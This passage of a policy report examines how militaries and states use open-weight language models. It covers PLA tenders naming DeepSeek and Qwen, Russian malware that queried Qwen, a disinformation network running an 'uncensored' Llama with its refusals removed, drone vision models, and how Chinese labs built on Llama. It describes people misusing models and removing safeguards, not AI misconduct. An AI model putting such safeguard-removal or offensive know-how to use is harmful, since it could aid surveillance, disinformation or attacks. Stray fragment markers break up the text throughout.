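Early reports also described actual use. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) recounts a South China Morning Post report of 23 March 2025 that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles and was studying combat applications. In May an engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters told Chinese media that his team was using DeepSeek. His account is close to confirmation of use because he was describing his own team's work, but that work was aeronautical research at a state-owned manufacturer, not a military operation.

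Two overlapping reviews appeared in October 2025. Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* draws on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis by Cheung and Lau (2025), found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

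The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about four and a half million in six months. Even 100 notices naming DeepSeek would be only one in 45,000. This ratio shows that the DeepSeek purchases were scattered ones by individual units, at least on the public platform. It does not measure how much the PLA cares about language models, because the total presumably includes every kind of supply an army needs. The PLA may also buy more through channels outsiders cannot see.

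The twelve-to-one ratio between DeepSeek and Qwen is also weak evidence about which model the PLA preferred. It comes from a small number of tenders that reporters happened to find in the year when DeepSeek was famous, and officials drafting a tender may name a model just because they have heard of it.

### What the contractors sold

Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts they examined for DeepSeek-based tools, and they suggest that state-owned companies may be slower to react to new technology. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company in northern China that is eligible to work on classified projects. The company's computing equipment relies mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and the company advertises its use of domestic components.

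100 Trust appears to earn a significant share of its revenue from defence contracts, which are worth tens of millions of yuan and are all for AI hardware. A contract award is stronger evidence than a tender, but these contracts prove only that the PLA and state defence companies bought servers. It is much less certain whether a given server now runs DeepSeek, and for whom.

The distinction between DeepSeek's model and the company was lost when the findings reached Congress. In December 2025 nine Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to put DeepSeek and other companies on its list of Chinese military companies. According to Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge War Department to List Chinese Tech Firms* (2025), which relies on an Epoch Times account of their letter, Jamestown found that DeepSeek itself held defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. Cheung and Lau attribute contracts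 of that size to 100 Trust. DeepSeek's model could be in many military systems even if the company has sold nothing to the PLA.

### Huawei chips and Nvidia chips

Sunny Cheung, who analysed several hundred PLA tenders for Jamestown, told Reuters that in 2025 the military relied more on contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips among military buyers but couldn't confirm the shift Cheung described.

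Its search of patents suggests that research still depends on American chips. Over two years, academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and at seven universities with close ties to the defence sector filed 35 applications that referred to Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 that referred to Huawei's Ascend hardware. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022, but the patents do not show when the chips arrived. A US congressional commission reported in 2026 that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Huawei lagged behind, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

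These findings are compatible because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A server or two may be enough for a few hundred officers, and the speed of each chip matters less. Domestic chips can therefore be good enough for a headquarters to run DeepSeek, even if they fall short of what a laboratory needs to train the next model.

An open-weight model trained on American chips can also benefit a system that contains none. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA is using Chinese language models trained on American processors. A contractor with the right software can run the finished weights on Huawei equipment. Export controls can still slow the training of future models, but they cannot undo the training already done on American chips.

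### Claims about speed and weapons

The most striking claims about DeepSeek in military systems come from universities and manufacturers. In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that a conventional planning team would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this.

It is unclear what the researchers compared. In 48 hours, their human planners would have had about 17 seconds for each scenario, hardly enough to read a description of one. The machine would have had less than 5 milliseconds. A large language model usually needs longer than that to produce a single word, although many copies can work at once. A conventional simulation probably did most of the calculation, while DeepSeek set up the scenarios or summarised the results. That could still be useful, but it would not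 mean that an army can plan an operation 3,600 times faster. Staff officers also have to decide which scenarios are worth considering and whether the assumptions are true.

In February 2025, NORINCO unveiled the P60, an autonomous vehicle that Reuters reported was powered by DeepSeek. It can carry out combat-support tasks at 50 kilometres an hour. At that speed it travels about 14 metres every second, so a model that takes two seconds to answer could not steer it. DeepSeek more plausibly interprets orders or plans routes, while faster and simpler programs do the driving. NORINCO showed the vehicle and advertised its connection with DeepSeek, but that does not establish that the PLA bought it or that it would work under fire.

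Researchers at Beihang University, which specialises in aviation, filed a patent in 2025 for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms against small, slow aircraft. Reuters cautions that patents do not necessarily describe working technology.

NUDT and related institutes have published figures that Cheung and Lau call impressive. According to one paper, DeepSeek's design takes about 40 per cent less energy to train than GPT-4-class models of the same accuracy. According to another, DeepSeek is about an eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough to run on a drone. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so both comparisons must depend on estimates. A drone also only runs the finished model, so the energy used in training makes no difference there, and no small drone can carry the computers needed to run DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model.

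DeepSeek also gave its name to the smaller Qwen and Llama models that it trained on R1's answers, and these are much easier to fit into a vehicle or a modest server. A military system identified in a notice only as "DeepSeek" may therefore contain a derivative of Qwen, or even of Meta's Llama.

### The PLA's doubts

Chinese military researchers have published many of the objections an outside sceptic would raise. Cheung and Lau report that experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They consider V3 better suited to such platforms, but say it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

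The experts' description of V3 as the more compact model is puzzling, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's pretrained version, and the two have the same number of parameters. Perhaps the experts meant that V3 does less computation per question, since R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. That would make V3 faster, but it would need just as much memory. Units do still have to choose between quick answers and more carefully reasoned ones, as the experts say, and this family of models may not meet the needs of a drone operator who requires both.

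Evaluations by defence research institutes found that response times fluctuated, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress and that the tests used small samples. Small samples are a serious problem for any system used near weapons. A system that passes 20 trials without a failure could still fail about one time in seven, because a system with that failure rate has roughly a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real combat.

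Such trials are difficult for the PLA to arrange. Its forces have little recent combat experience and lack many of the datasets they need, including classified images of foreign equipment and recordings of radar signals, according to three CSET researchers whose work The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises. The researchers also argue that Chinese leaders distrust their own officers and may be tempted to use AI to make up for the officers' inexperience. If so, officers would depend heavily on AI without the experience to spot its bad recommendations.

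Other Chinese analysts worry that openness itself could expose code, help an enemy manipulate the model or lead to data leaks. Running the model on an isolated network reduces the risk of leaks, but an enemy can still download the same weights and take its time searching for inputs that make the model fail. Fine-tuning may not remove these weaknesses. A closed model developed only for the military would be harder to study this way but would cost far more.

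Cheung and Lau list three safeguards that supporters of wide deployment propose: federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. Watermark tracing helps to identify where an output or a copy came from, and multifactor authentication controls who can log in, but neither would stop an authorised officer from receiving an over-aggressive list of targets. To prevent that, the PLA would need better tests and people with enough time and knowledge to reject the model's suggestions.

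China's police have similar ambitions, and their results have also been modest so far. Local forces are testing DeepSeek to combine case data and advise officers on the spot, but Cheung and Lau report that most of these projects are pilots and that police mainly use the model to draft documents.

### More models in the notices of 2026

CSET's February 2026 study of the PLA's wish list covers thousands of requests for proposals from January 2023 to December 2024. That period ends just as DeepSeek became prominent, so the study mostly describes what the military wanted before then. In April, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) drew on three years of notices and concluded that the PLA was actively adopting commercially available language models. The observatory, which is part of CSET, had found requests to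 deploy models from some of China's top AI developers. A request to deploy a model is stronger evidence of adoption than a research paper, but it doesn't show that the model was deployed.

The House committees published their report on 20 November 2026. Most of it concerns American companies' use of Chinese models, and its recommendations include restrictions on that use. Both chairmen are Republicans who favour a hard line on Chinese technology, so they had reason to select the most alarming notices. The ones they cite are nevertheless more specific than much of the earlier evidence. IANS describes five:

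| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, adaptable for local use | GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Tools for writing software and building AI agents on an internal network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with writing and checking medical records and with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
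| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems | DeepSeek |

All five documents show only what the military said it wanted. The May document is the most tentative, because it asked suppliers for comments before any purchase. The cyber range notice is the most worrying, because it asked for a model that could support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Armies practise attacks partly to defend their own networks, and the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But an agent that learns to break into practice systems could be used against real ones, and the notice would look much the same whether the aim was defence or attack.

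DeepSeek appears in all four of the 2026 notices and Qwen in three. The committees selected too few notices to establish a trend, but these suggest that the PLA does not depend on DeepSeek alone. The medical notice would accept either family, and the May notice requires the system to work with four families from four companies. A buyer who treats two models as interchangeable would lose little if one disappeared, and could switch to a better model as soon as one came out.

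### Why the supplier changed

Like ChatBIT's developers, the PLA units of 2026 wanted a general-purpose model that they could run and alter themselves. By then they had a domestic alternative to Llama in R1, which was trained on much more Chinese text.

Political considerations also favored domestic models. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese writers celebrate DeepSeek as a success for "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning Chinese control of the AI that the country's institutions rely on. Researchers at the People's Public Security University of China warned in 2024 that careless use of ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Haver points to the opposite risk, that an intelligence service using models trained to follow the Communist Party's ideology may get analysis that fits what its leaders want to hear.

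The move to domestic models makes Meta's licence terms irrelevant to most of the new systems and the PLA's access harder for Washington to influence. The earlier American releases may still have been useful to the PLA, which had at least two years to learn from them. The new supply also depends partly on the United States for the chips used to train the models, and Chinese military researchers have written about training models on the outputs of American ones.

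### Military-civil fusion and the laboratories

Commercial technology officially reaches the PLA through military-civil fusion, a policy under which Beijing encourages civilian companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, from September 2025, examines how much the policy has changed who supplies the military. The researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winning organisations and studied the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

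Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. Defense One (2025) cites iFlytek, which makes speech translation apps, and PIESAT, which sells AI-enabled geospatial data. But the nonstate companies averaged only about three contracts each, and eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or defence-affiliated research institutions. CSET concludes that traditional suppliers continue to lead while the newcomers play a substantial role, but it can't say whether military-civil fusion caused the change.

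The awards show that a network of small commercial suppliers was already selling AI to the PLA when DeepSeek released R1. Most of these suppliers were not under American sanctions. They could download a free model and add it to what they sold. The awards don't measure DeepSeek's adoption, because they cover all kinds of AI, from drones to translation, and stop in December 2024.

It is much less clear how far the laboratories take part. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The quoted statement includes no example, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions about military use. The tenders don't show whether DeepSeek was involved, because a contractor can install the model without its help. American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb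 told the House committees that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and had neither paid a Chinese developer nor made a commercial agreement with one.

In an annex to their report, the House committees wrote that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, this phrase usually means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement.

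The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have come to buy a product, ask for a special model, warn the company about hackers or inspect its security. The committees presented the visits separately from the procurement records, and no public evidence connects them with the 2024 notice for GLM. The House Homeland Security Committee also says that the investigation drew on classified briefings and that the report has a classified annex, so outsiders may be unable to check the basis of the claim.

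Seyfferth (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation on the German website Dr. Web, reports that four of Zhipu's founders had earlier worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This makes contact between Zhipu and China's security services more plausible, but it does not show that the company adapted GLM for them.

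The laboratories' cooperation could matter more to the PLA if they stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg, November 2026) reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before release, and that China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or military targets. If the most capable versions were not public, a small contractor could not download one and install it for the PLA on its own. The PLA would have to get it from the developer, who might supply it willingly or under pressure from Beijing. A foreign military that now relies on the public releases would not have that option.

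## Reported uses by Russia and other states

Russia has no models comparable to China's DeepSeek or Qwen, so its armed forces and intelligence services have more reason than China's to use models that foreign developers publish. Researchers have documented some of this use, though in less detail than they have for China. The known cases in Iran and North Korea mostly involve closed chatbots.

### Malware that queried a Qwen model

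In July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that malware aimed at the country's security and defence sector used a language model. Its summary, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), links the activity "with moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Security Affairs' *LameHug*, which quotes the original alert, identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA gave no reasons for naming APT28, so the attackers' identity is less certain than the model's.

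The attackers reached Qwen through a service that Hugging Face runs instead of hosting it themselves, so they gave up the privacy and control that come with holding the weights. The open release still helped them indirectly, because it allowed a company other than Alibaba to offer the model.

The open model was most likely a convenience for APT28, which could probably have used a closed model instead. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to APT28 and other state-linked groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger Russian espionage operation that relied on Claude. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and Anthropic considers it consistent with public reporting on another Russian group, Midnight Blizzard.

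### CopyCop's own Llama models

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that publishes pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian stories. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the network set up about 300 sites in 2025. The company considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU helped pay for the servers on which Dougan runs language models.

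The evidence that CopyCop hosts its own models is fairly strong. Dougan said so in an interview with French media, and footage of his screen showed a script that calls Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, meaning one altered to rarely refuse requests. He also said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on.

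The exact model is less certain. Recorded Future names two likely candidates, both uncensored derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, partly because they were the most popular ones available. Its analysis is inconsistent about whether the base model was Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Llama 3 is the better guess, because the training cutoff the analysis cites, March 2023, is the one Meta gives for that size of Llama 3.

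Open weights mattered more to CopyCop than to APT28. Dougan complained that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news. He can retrain a model on TASS articles on his own server, where no provider can refuse his requests or close his account. But he did not need Llama in particular, since Mistral and Qwen models of similar size were also free to download. The network was using language models by May 2024, only a few weeks after Meta released Llama 3, so it may well have started with a different model.

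Dougan's independence had a drawback, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop's sites have published the model's confused replies to the operators. One "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine ended with the model's comment that "the tone is objective and factual".

The model also does the less influential part of the work, which is rewriting articles from real news outlets to make the sites look genuine and helping the network publish in languages such as Turkish and Swahili. The stories that regularly attract large audiences are deepfakes, forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers, which Dougan and the think tank prepare separately. Llama made CopyCop cheaper to expand, but there is little sign that it made the network more persuasive.

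### Vision models on drones

Russian drones increasingly use software that recognises objects in camera images. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives the box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of open detectors that does this in a single pass through the network, which is fast enough for live video. Engineers can fine-tune it on labelled pictures of the objects they want to find.

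*How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists YOLO among the models that Russian developers adapt for military use. It is harder to show which model a particular drone carries. The best-known example is the V2U, a strike drone that Russian forces were using on the Sumy front in 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer is a Chinese product built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module. This hardware can run an open vision model, but its presence does not establish that the V2U uses one.

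Analysts also disagree about how independent such drones are. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that lock onto a target and follow it after losing contact with the operator, but still need a person to tell them what to attack. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the V2U is likely an exception, because the intercepted drones had no communication equipment that would let an operator control them.

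Whoever is right, these drones have little bearing on whether developers should publish the weights of general-purpose language models. The smallest YOLO versions take up a few megabytes and have about 3 million parameters, roughly 1/4,000 as many as the 13-billion-parameter Llama that ChatBIT's developers used. A detector can't summarise a report, write a program or answer a question. Researchers published the first YOLO in 2015, eight years before Llama, and anyone with a good graphics card can train a similar detector.

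A rule for general-purpose models would therefore not have covered them. For instance, the US government definition used in NTIA's 2024 inquiry covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so it would also have excluded the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that CopyCop probably uses.

Ukraine relies on the same public technology. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that most of the algorithms that steer Ukrainian drones through their final approach derive from free, open-source models. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian engineers use existing vision models to save time and money. Both sides have the models, so neither gains much advantage from them.

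Combat footage and suitable chips are harder to get. In 2025 the Russian military began to collect drone video systematically, partly as training data. It also has a domestic toolkit for building vision models, Platform-GNS, which its developers give to defence companies for free. It still depends on foreign chips. Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems and found that American companies supplied 57 per cent of the processors.

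Anthropic found Russian developers, probably freelancers, using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The design combined a narrow vision model, trained on Ukrainian combat footage, with a small general-purpose language model that would choose between attacking, observing and returning. Jamming can cut a drone's connection to a remote model, so the language model had to run on board, and the developers needed its weights. They had tested their code in simulation and on some circuit boards, but Anthropic reported no combat use and could not verify their claims of state funding.

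### Russian developers and foreign language models

Russian companies have adapted language models developed abroad. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its T-pro model on a Qwen base and published the result. This shows that Russian engineers can do this kind of work, but it is not evidence of military use.

Two CSIS studies link the practice to the armed forces. Bondar reports that Russian developers build government and military applications on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. CSIS adds that the developers install the models on closed, tightly controlled local systems. Both studies draw on official documents and on more than 150 Telegram channels and groups where engineers and volunteers discuss their work. Because their sources overlap so much, neither independently confirms the other. The studies are good evidence that developers adapt these models, but weaker evidence that any particular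 unit depends on one.

Russia's results so far seem modest. According to CSIS, the Russian military rates its technology for analysing images and sound at 6 to 9 on the technology readiness scale, but its language processing at only 1 to 3. The scale runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in use. The military's text tools were therefore still experimental, even though capable open-weight models had been available for years. CSIS attributes this to immature system designs, a shortage of certified software and organisational barriers, none of which a better base model would remove.

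A closed foreign model would be no substitute for tasks that involve secrets, so the realistic alternative is a Russian model.

In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin insisted that defence and the security services use only domestically developed AI. Taken literally, this would rule out Llama and Qwen, but in practice officials may accept a foreign model that Russians have retrained and installed on their own machines. Astra Linux, which the defence ministry adopted in 2013 to reduce its dependence on Microsoft, is a precedent. It is a Russian operating system built on Linux, which programmers around the world develop.

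### Iran, North Korea and Mali

The documented Iranian cases involve closed models. Anthropic reports that users linked to Iran used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, compile public information on American naval forces, and design parts of a domestic surveillance system. In northern Yemen, a group developing guided rockets used Claude in place of software engineers, but its one known test flight appears to have failed. North Korea's best-known case also involves closed models. A North Korean hacking group was among those whose accounts OpenAI closed in 2024.

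These cases do not show that Iran and North Korea prefer closed models, because Anthropic and OpenAI can see what their customers do, while nobody can monitor a downloaded model on a computer in Tehran or Pyongyang. Outsiders learned about CopyCop's servers largely because Dougan talked about them and his sites published the model's mistakes, so a more careful user might never be discovered.

A surveillance platform in Mali shows what a state can gain by combining a closed model with local ones. A developer used Claude to help design and program the platform for a state intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models. It covers the country's three mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. One part writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the developer removed its warrant requirement. Anthropic banned the developer, which ended Claude's part in the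 work, but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the installed system. If the system had relied on Claude to run, it would have stopped working, at least until its operators found another provider.

### What Russia gains compared with China

Russia's national AI strategy names the United States and China as the world's leaders and, according to Bondar, does not present Russia as a competitor in frontier research. It acknowledges that the country has limited access to advanced computing and aims to raise domestic computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (10^18 operations a second) by 2030.

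Russia's stated capacity of 0.073 exaflops is small for training AI models. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations at roughly six per parameter per token (C ≈ 6ND). The same training would occupy all of Russia's stated capacity for about 114 days at full efficiency, or about nine months at a more realistic 40 per cent. The true time could be several times shorter, because official figures often count high-precision arithmetic and AI training uses faster, less precise operations. Even so, Russia would have had to devote a large share of its computing capacity to training an equivalent of one of Meta's small models.

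The 2030 target would make small models easy to train but would not bring Russia close to the frontier. One exaflop sustained for a full year is about 3 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

Russian companies, notably Sber and Yandex, train their own language models, so Russia has alternatives to foreign releases. But these models are weaker than China's, so each strong open-weight release is more useful to Russia than to China. A Russian unit that lost access to every foreign model would have to use a less capable domestic one or wait for domestic models to improve.

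Russia mostly adapts finished open models for particular tasks. Chinese laboratories also have the chips and specialists to study an open model's design and train a better one, and the PLA then benefits from their work. Russia produced only 3,048 AI graduates in 2022 and hopes to reach 15,500 a year by 2030.

Russia can keep the models it has already downloaded, but it increasingly depends on Chinese companies for better ones. If more of those companies withhold their strongest weights, Russia's access to new models may depend on what Beijing is willing to share privately.

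## What competing labs took from released models

In 2023 several Chinese companies published large language models whose designs closely resembled Llama's. Critics said the companies had built them on Llama, which can mean very different things.

A lab can copy a model's architecture and perhaps some of the code that implements it. Its engineers then have less work to do to find an architecture that trains reliably, and they can use software others have written for it, but the lab still has to pay for all of the pretraining. If it starts from the released weights instead, it avoids most or all of that cost. A lab can also learn from another developer's published methods, such as how to filter training text. This mainly helps it avoid failed experiments, and it works even if the developer never releases any weights.

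### Yi and the renamed components

The Beijing company 01.AI, founded by the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, released its model Yi-34B in early November 2023. Within days the Hugging Face user ehartford pointed out that Yi's architecture was identical to Llama's except for the names of two components, and he asked 01.AI to use Llama's names.

Yi's tensors, the arrays of numbers inside the model, had different names from Llama's. Software written for Llama finds each tensor by its name, so it could not load Yi. A user named chargoddard republished Yi-34B with Llama's names, and the standard Llama code could then load it. This is good evidence that the two models share a design, but it doesn't show where the numbers in Yi's tensors came from.

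According to TechNode (2023), 01.AI told Chinese media that its design was based on the proven structure of GPT, which is true of almost every language model. Its open-source director, Richard Lin, was more direct on Hugging Face, where he apologised and wrote that the team had renamed the components during experiments and forgotten to change them back. The company also denied trying to hide the model's origins, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*.

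In February 2024 the New York Times wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology and trained its system with new data to make it more powerful. A reader would conclude that 01.AI's model, Yi, started from the parameters of Meta's Llama. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the discussion on Hugging Face.

EleutherAI argued that Meta had invented none of the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original transformer, the network design Google researchers published in 2017. Google researchers also introduced SwiGLU, a function used inside each layer, and grouped-query attention, which makes a model cheaper to run. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced rotary embeddings, which help the network keep track of word order. 01.AI could have found all of these in published papers. Meta combined them and showed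 that the combination worked at scale, which was still useful. 01.AI has credited Llama with reducing the work of building a model from scratch.

Meta did not publish the sources of Llama 2's training data or its training software, which would have helped a competitor more than what it released. 01.AI had to produce both itself. The company writes in its technical report, *Yi* (2024), that it based its code on Llama's but pretrained its models from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. Its engineers built a series of filters to remove spam, duplicates and incoherent pages, then fine-tuned the chat models on fewer than 10,000 examples, each checked by an engineer. 01.AI attributes Yi's performance mainly to this work on data.

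The model's dimensions support the company's account. Yi-34B represents each token with 7,168 numbers and has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. The Llama closest to it in size uses 6,656 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000. 01.AI would have had to enlarge nearly every matrix to start from that model. This argument does not work for the smaller Yi-6B, which uses 4,096 numbers per token, the same as the smallest Llama.

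The dispute also raised a legal question, because Meta's licence forbade using Llama 2 to improve other language models. Some commenters on Hugging Face argued that using Llama's code in Yi broke this rule. Others replied that the licence covered Meta's weights and that nobody can own a network's layout. One commenter, who had helped add Llama to Hugging Face's software library, wrote that the library's version of the code was not subject to Meta's licence.

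### Early Qwen, DeepSeek and the Chinese versions of Llama

Alibaba acknowledged from the start that it had borrowed from Llama. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had adopted Llama's approach because many people considered it the best open model, and they listed their changes, most of them small. They also started from a vocabulary that OpenAI had published for its own models and added common Chinese characters and words, so part of Qwen came from a developer of closed models. But Alibaba pretrained the models itself, on up to 3 trillion tokens.

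DeepSeek's first language models followed the same pattern. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes the 7-billion-parameter version as having the same architecture as Llama. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024) reports that DeepSeek trained this version and a 67-billion-parameter one on 2 trillion tokens.

Other Chinese developers did start from Llama's parameters. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) describes one of the best-documented attempts. Llama's vocabulary contained fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and the model needed three or four tokens for each of the others. The team added about 18,000 Chinese tokens to the vocabulary. This shortened one 28-character sentence from 35 tokens to 16, so the model could read and write Chinese about twice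 as fast.

The team then continued Llama's pretraining on Chinese text, using LoRA to keep the cost down. The basic versions used 20 gigabytes of text and the "Plus" versions 120 gigabytes. The largest runs needed 48 Nvidia A40 chips, which a university or a small company could afford to rent.

The formula C ≈ 6ND gives a rough idea of how much pretraining each developer did itself:

| Model | Pretrained from scratch? | Developer's own pretraining text | Estimated operations |
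|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | Yes | 3.1 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Qwen-14B | Yes | 3 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Yes | 2 trillion tokens | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinese LLaMA Plus 13B | No, started from Llama | 120 GB, or about 23 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^21 |

(The last token count assumes three bytes per Chinese character and the same number of tokens per character as in the example sentence.)

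Cui and colleagues added only about 2 per cent to the computation that Meta had used to train their base model. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, by contrast, took almost as much computation as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took 8.4 × 10^23 operations by the same formula. Copying the design may have saved DeepSeek's engineers some time, but it hardly reduced the number of chips they needed.

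The labs had a good reason to pay for pretraining, because Llama was poor at Chinese. Bai and colleagues tested models on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions with four options each, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 31.8 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 50.1. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, a tenth of the size of that Llama 2, scored 63.5. Qwen had no such advantage on MMLU, a similar test in English, where its 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 and the largest Llama 2 scored 69.8. These are Alibaba's own figures, but the gap in Chinese is too big for favourable test settings to explain.

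Meta's experience also suggests that the architecture was the least valuable part of Llama. Meta writes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that Llama 3's architecture differs little from its predecessors' and that the model's gains came mainly from better data and more training.

By 2025 Alibaba no longer needed Llama as a reference point. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the new design with earlier Qwen designs, though Qwen3 still uses the same standard components as Llama. The amount of training had changed much more than the design. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a study of how to train families of models efficiently, lists 36 trillion training tokens for even the smallest Qwen3 model, twelve times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen-14B two years earlier.

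### How outsiders detect descent

Developers do not always disclose where a model came from, so outsiders look for traces. The easiest place to look is the configuration file, a short text file that lists the design's name and the network's dimensions. Software needs it to set up the network before loading the parameters.

A configuration file is good evidence that two models share a design, but weaker evidence that one descends from the other. After 01.AI adopted Llama's names, JosephusCheung wrote in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives* that the company had updated Yi as a derivative of Llama, and asked it to clarify its ownership of models derived from Yi. 01.AI answered that Yi was not a derivative of Llama and that the Llama entry in Yi's configuration file showed only which architecture it used. Component names have the same weakness, and a developer who wanted to hide a model's origins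 could easily change them.

Comparing the models' parameters is more reliable. An analyst takes the same matrix from both models and calculates how strongly the numbers in matching positions correlate. Two unrelated 5,120 by 5,120 matrices of random numbers would typically show a correlation of about 0.0002, which is 1 divided by the square root of 26 million. The correlation between unrelated trained models may be somewhat higher, because their parameters are not completely random. Fine-tuning changes most numbers only slightly, so the correlation between a base model and its derivative usually stays close to 1.

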